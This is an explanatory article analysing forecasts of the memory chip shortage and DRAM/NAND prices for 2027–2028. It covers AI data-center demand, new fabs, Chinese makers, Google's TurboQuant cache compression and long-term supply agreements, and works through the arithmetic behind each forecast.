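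The forecasts also differ on how far prices will fall. Goldman expects the price of conventional DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and then fall 19% in 2028, which would leave the 2028 average about 7% above the 2026 average (1.32 × 0.81 = 1.07). GF expects a price of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and gives $12, $8 and $4 as possible prices for 2028. TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* describes $8 as the most likely. GF calls $4 "pre-AI pricing", but the earlier prices that Counterpoint's MS Hwang recalled come to only $1.60–2.40 per gigabyte.

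GF's forecasts are hard to reconcile, because it expects the price to halve while the shortfall narrows only from 5% to 4%. Gartner's forecast for 2026 paired a 6.3% shortfall with a 125% price rise. If the same relationship held as prices fell, narrowing the shortfall by one percentage point would lower them by about 12% (2.25^(−1/6.3) = 0.88). Goldman's forecast improvement of 3.9 points would lower them by about 40%, twice the fall Goldman expects. The relationship is rough, but it suggests that GF either overestimates how far prices will fall or underestimates how fast the shortage will ease.

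Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 have already changed a lot. TrendForce once predicted memory revenue of $842.7 billion for 2027, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. Its November figures for DRAM and NAND add up to about $1,572 billion, 87% more, even after the latest cut. In August, Goldman told clients that worries about memory were overdone, 金融界's *高盛：市场对存储器行业担忧过度，重申三星电子及SK海力士“买入”评级* (2026) reported. Three months later, Goldman changed its 2028 forecast for conventional DRAM prices from a 5% fall to a 19% fall. A forecast that the shortage will end in a specific quarter more than a year away could easily be wrong by several quarters.

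### How much AI companies spend

TrendForce expects cloud providers' capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, and SK Hynix expects more than 60%. A fairly small change in cloud providers' demand for memory could turn the shortage into a surplus.

Suppose customers want 100 units of DRAM in 2026, 55 for data centers and 45 for phones, PCs and other devices, and makers supply 95. In 2027 supply grows by 25%, to about 119, while demand for devices falls by 10%, to 40.5. If data center demand grows by 50%, total demand is 123 and the market is still about 3.5% short. If it grows by only 35%, total demand is just under 115 and makers have a surplus of about 3.5%.

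Rising prices also reduce how much memory a given budget buys. If the average price rises by 38% in 2027, cloud providers that spend 50% more on memory will get only 9% more of it (1.50 ÷ 1.38 = 1.09). To get 50% more, they would have to roughly double their memory spending, which would leave less for processors and buildings. This is a strong reason to expect prices to level off in 2027 even if AI companies remain optimistic.

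SK Hynix's best argument against a sudden stop is that the electric power secured for data centers has more than doubled in a year. Companies that reserve power for a site usually intend to fill it with servers. But they can delay the servers, and leaving power unused for a year costs much less than owning a building full of GPUs without customers.

### New fabs and Chinese makers

New fabs can't do much to lower prices before 2028. TrendForce does not expect fabs opening in 2027 to raise production meaningfully until the second half of that year, and chips take months to make after that. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Morgan Stanley also expects the new supply from late 2027 and warned that it could hurt memory makers' profits from 2028. TrendForce's date for the first price fall is therefore about the earliest that new fabs alone could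 cause one, and an earlier fall would require weaker demand.

China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is growing faster than its larger rivals. Goldman assumes CXMT's output in bits will grow by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. Goldman also expects CXMT to start selling older types of HBM in 2027 and to have 6% of the HBM market in 2028.

CXMT is still too small to end the shortage alone. If it made 6% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026 and grew at the rates Goldman forecasts while the rest of the industry grew by 25% a year, its growth above that rate would add about 0.9% to world supply by 2028. That would account for roughly a quarter of the improvement Goldman expects. Goldman also cites weak demand from phone and PC makers, which probably matters more.

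GF noted that Chinese DRAM makers were still struggling to meet demand at home. Their output can still help buyers elsewhere, because a Chinese phone maker that buys from CXMT no longer needs those chips from Samsung. In NAND, China's YMTC already ships about a sixth of the industry's bits, so a similar rate of growth there would add much more to supply. This is one more reason to expect NAND to get cheaper before DRAM does.

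### Methods that use less memory

Shares in memory companies fell in March 2026 after Google drew attention to TurboQuant, a method for running AI models with less memory. Investors worried that data centers would need fewer chips.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it stores lists of numbers that it uses to produce later tokens. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation, and a GPU that serves many users holds a separate cache for each. TurboQuant reduces each number from the usual 16 bits to about 3, which makes the cache more than five times smaller.

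Three bits can represent only eight values, so simple rounding would lose too much detail, especially when a few numbers in a list are much larger than the others. TurboQuant first randomly rotates the list, like turning an arrow without changing its length. This spreads the size of the largest numbers across the whole list, so the same small set of values suits them all. One of the bits stores a correction that keeps rounding errors from consistently pushing the model's calculations in one direction.

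TurboQuant shrinks only the cache. Suppose a GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, with 150 occupied by the model and 138 by users' caches. TurboQuant would shrink the caches to about 26 gigabytes, reducing total memory use by 39%, to about 176 gigabytes. Training uses memory in other ways and would benefit much less.

The usual reply is that people use more AI when it gets cheaper. In the example, only the caches grow with use, so use would have to grow to more than five times its old level to fill the memory that TurboQuant frees (138 ÷ 26 = 5.3). Whether it would grow that much depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, but in a shortage the GPU's owner can also give the freed memory to users already waiting or let existing users have longer conversations.

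NVIDIA's reported switch from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks for some products supports this reply. SK Hynix said customers used thinner stacks to build more AI systems from a limited supply of memory. Contract prices for conventional DRAM also kept rising steeply in the months after March. Neither fact rules out a larger effect later, once memory no longer limits the number of AI systems. Goldman still lists more efficient use of memory and data center delays among the main risks to its forecast.

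### The memory cycle and long-term agreements

Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. This happens because chipmakers must decide to build a fab long before it sells its first chips. Suppose customers want 100 units, three makers supply 95 in total, and each plans a fab that will add 5. Any one of these fabs would be enough to close the gap, but all three get built. By the time they open, demand has grown to 105 and supply to 110.

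The price can then fall far, because a maker that has paid for a fab will keep it running as long as sales cover materials, power and wages. GF's margin forecasts imply production costs of about $1.60 per gigabyte, a tenth of the price it expects in 2027. Even at $4, makers would earn a 60% gross margin, so they would have little reason to stop production quickly.

Long-term agreements could make a downturn milder for memory makers. Micron has signed 26, with $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, and it says customers must pay for the memory whether they take it or not. Only some of these agreements set a price or a price range. SK Hynix's agreements include a price range and deposits. TechInsights expects memory makers' operating margins to settle above the averages of past cycles.

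The agreements work only if customers keep to them when the market price drops. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay at least $8 per gigabyte and has paid a deposit of $2 per gigabyte. If the market price falls to $6.50, breaking the agreement would save $1.50 but lose the $2 deposit, so the customer stays. If the price falls to $4, the customer would come out $2 ahead by leaving, and might then stay only if it feared a lawsuit or a low place in the queue during the next shortage.

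Goldman calculated that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its forecast before customers had a real financial reason to break their agreements. With GF's 2027 price of $16 per gigabyte and Goldman's expected 19% decline, that threshold would be about $6–9 in 2028, a range that includes GF's most likely price of $8. Customers could therefore have reason to break their agreements in a downturn that GF considers normal, although Goldman expects broken agreements to do limited damage.

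GF thinks makers might cut production to defend the minimum prices in their agreements. They did cut output in the last slump, but only after prices had collapsed. The agreements can also make the glut worse by giving makers the confidence to build. SK Hynix said it would expand capacity because of the demand it had secured. If AI companies have overestimated their 2029 needs, the agreements will have helped pay for unneeded fabs.

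Investors seem to expect the old cycle to continue. On November 23, less than four weeks after SK Hynix forecast a shortage until 2030, its shares closed at their lowest price since mid-April. Goldman's analysis suggests that the share price already allowed for no growth in cloud providers' spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's earlier forecast.

When prices fall, phone and PC makers may benefit first. If half of all DRAM is sold under agreements with minimum prices that stop it from getting cheaper, the average price can fall 20% only if the price of the other half falls 40%. The buyers who paid the steepest increases in 2026 because they had no agreement would then get the largest reductions, while cloud providers would keep paying the minimum prices they had accepted to secure supply during the shortage.
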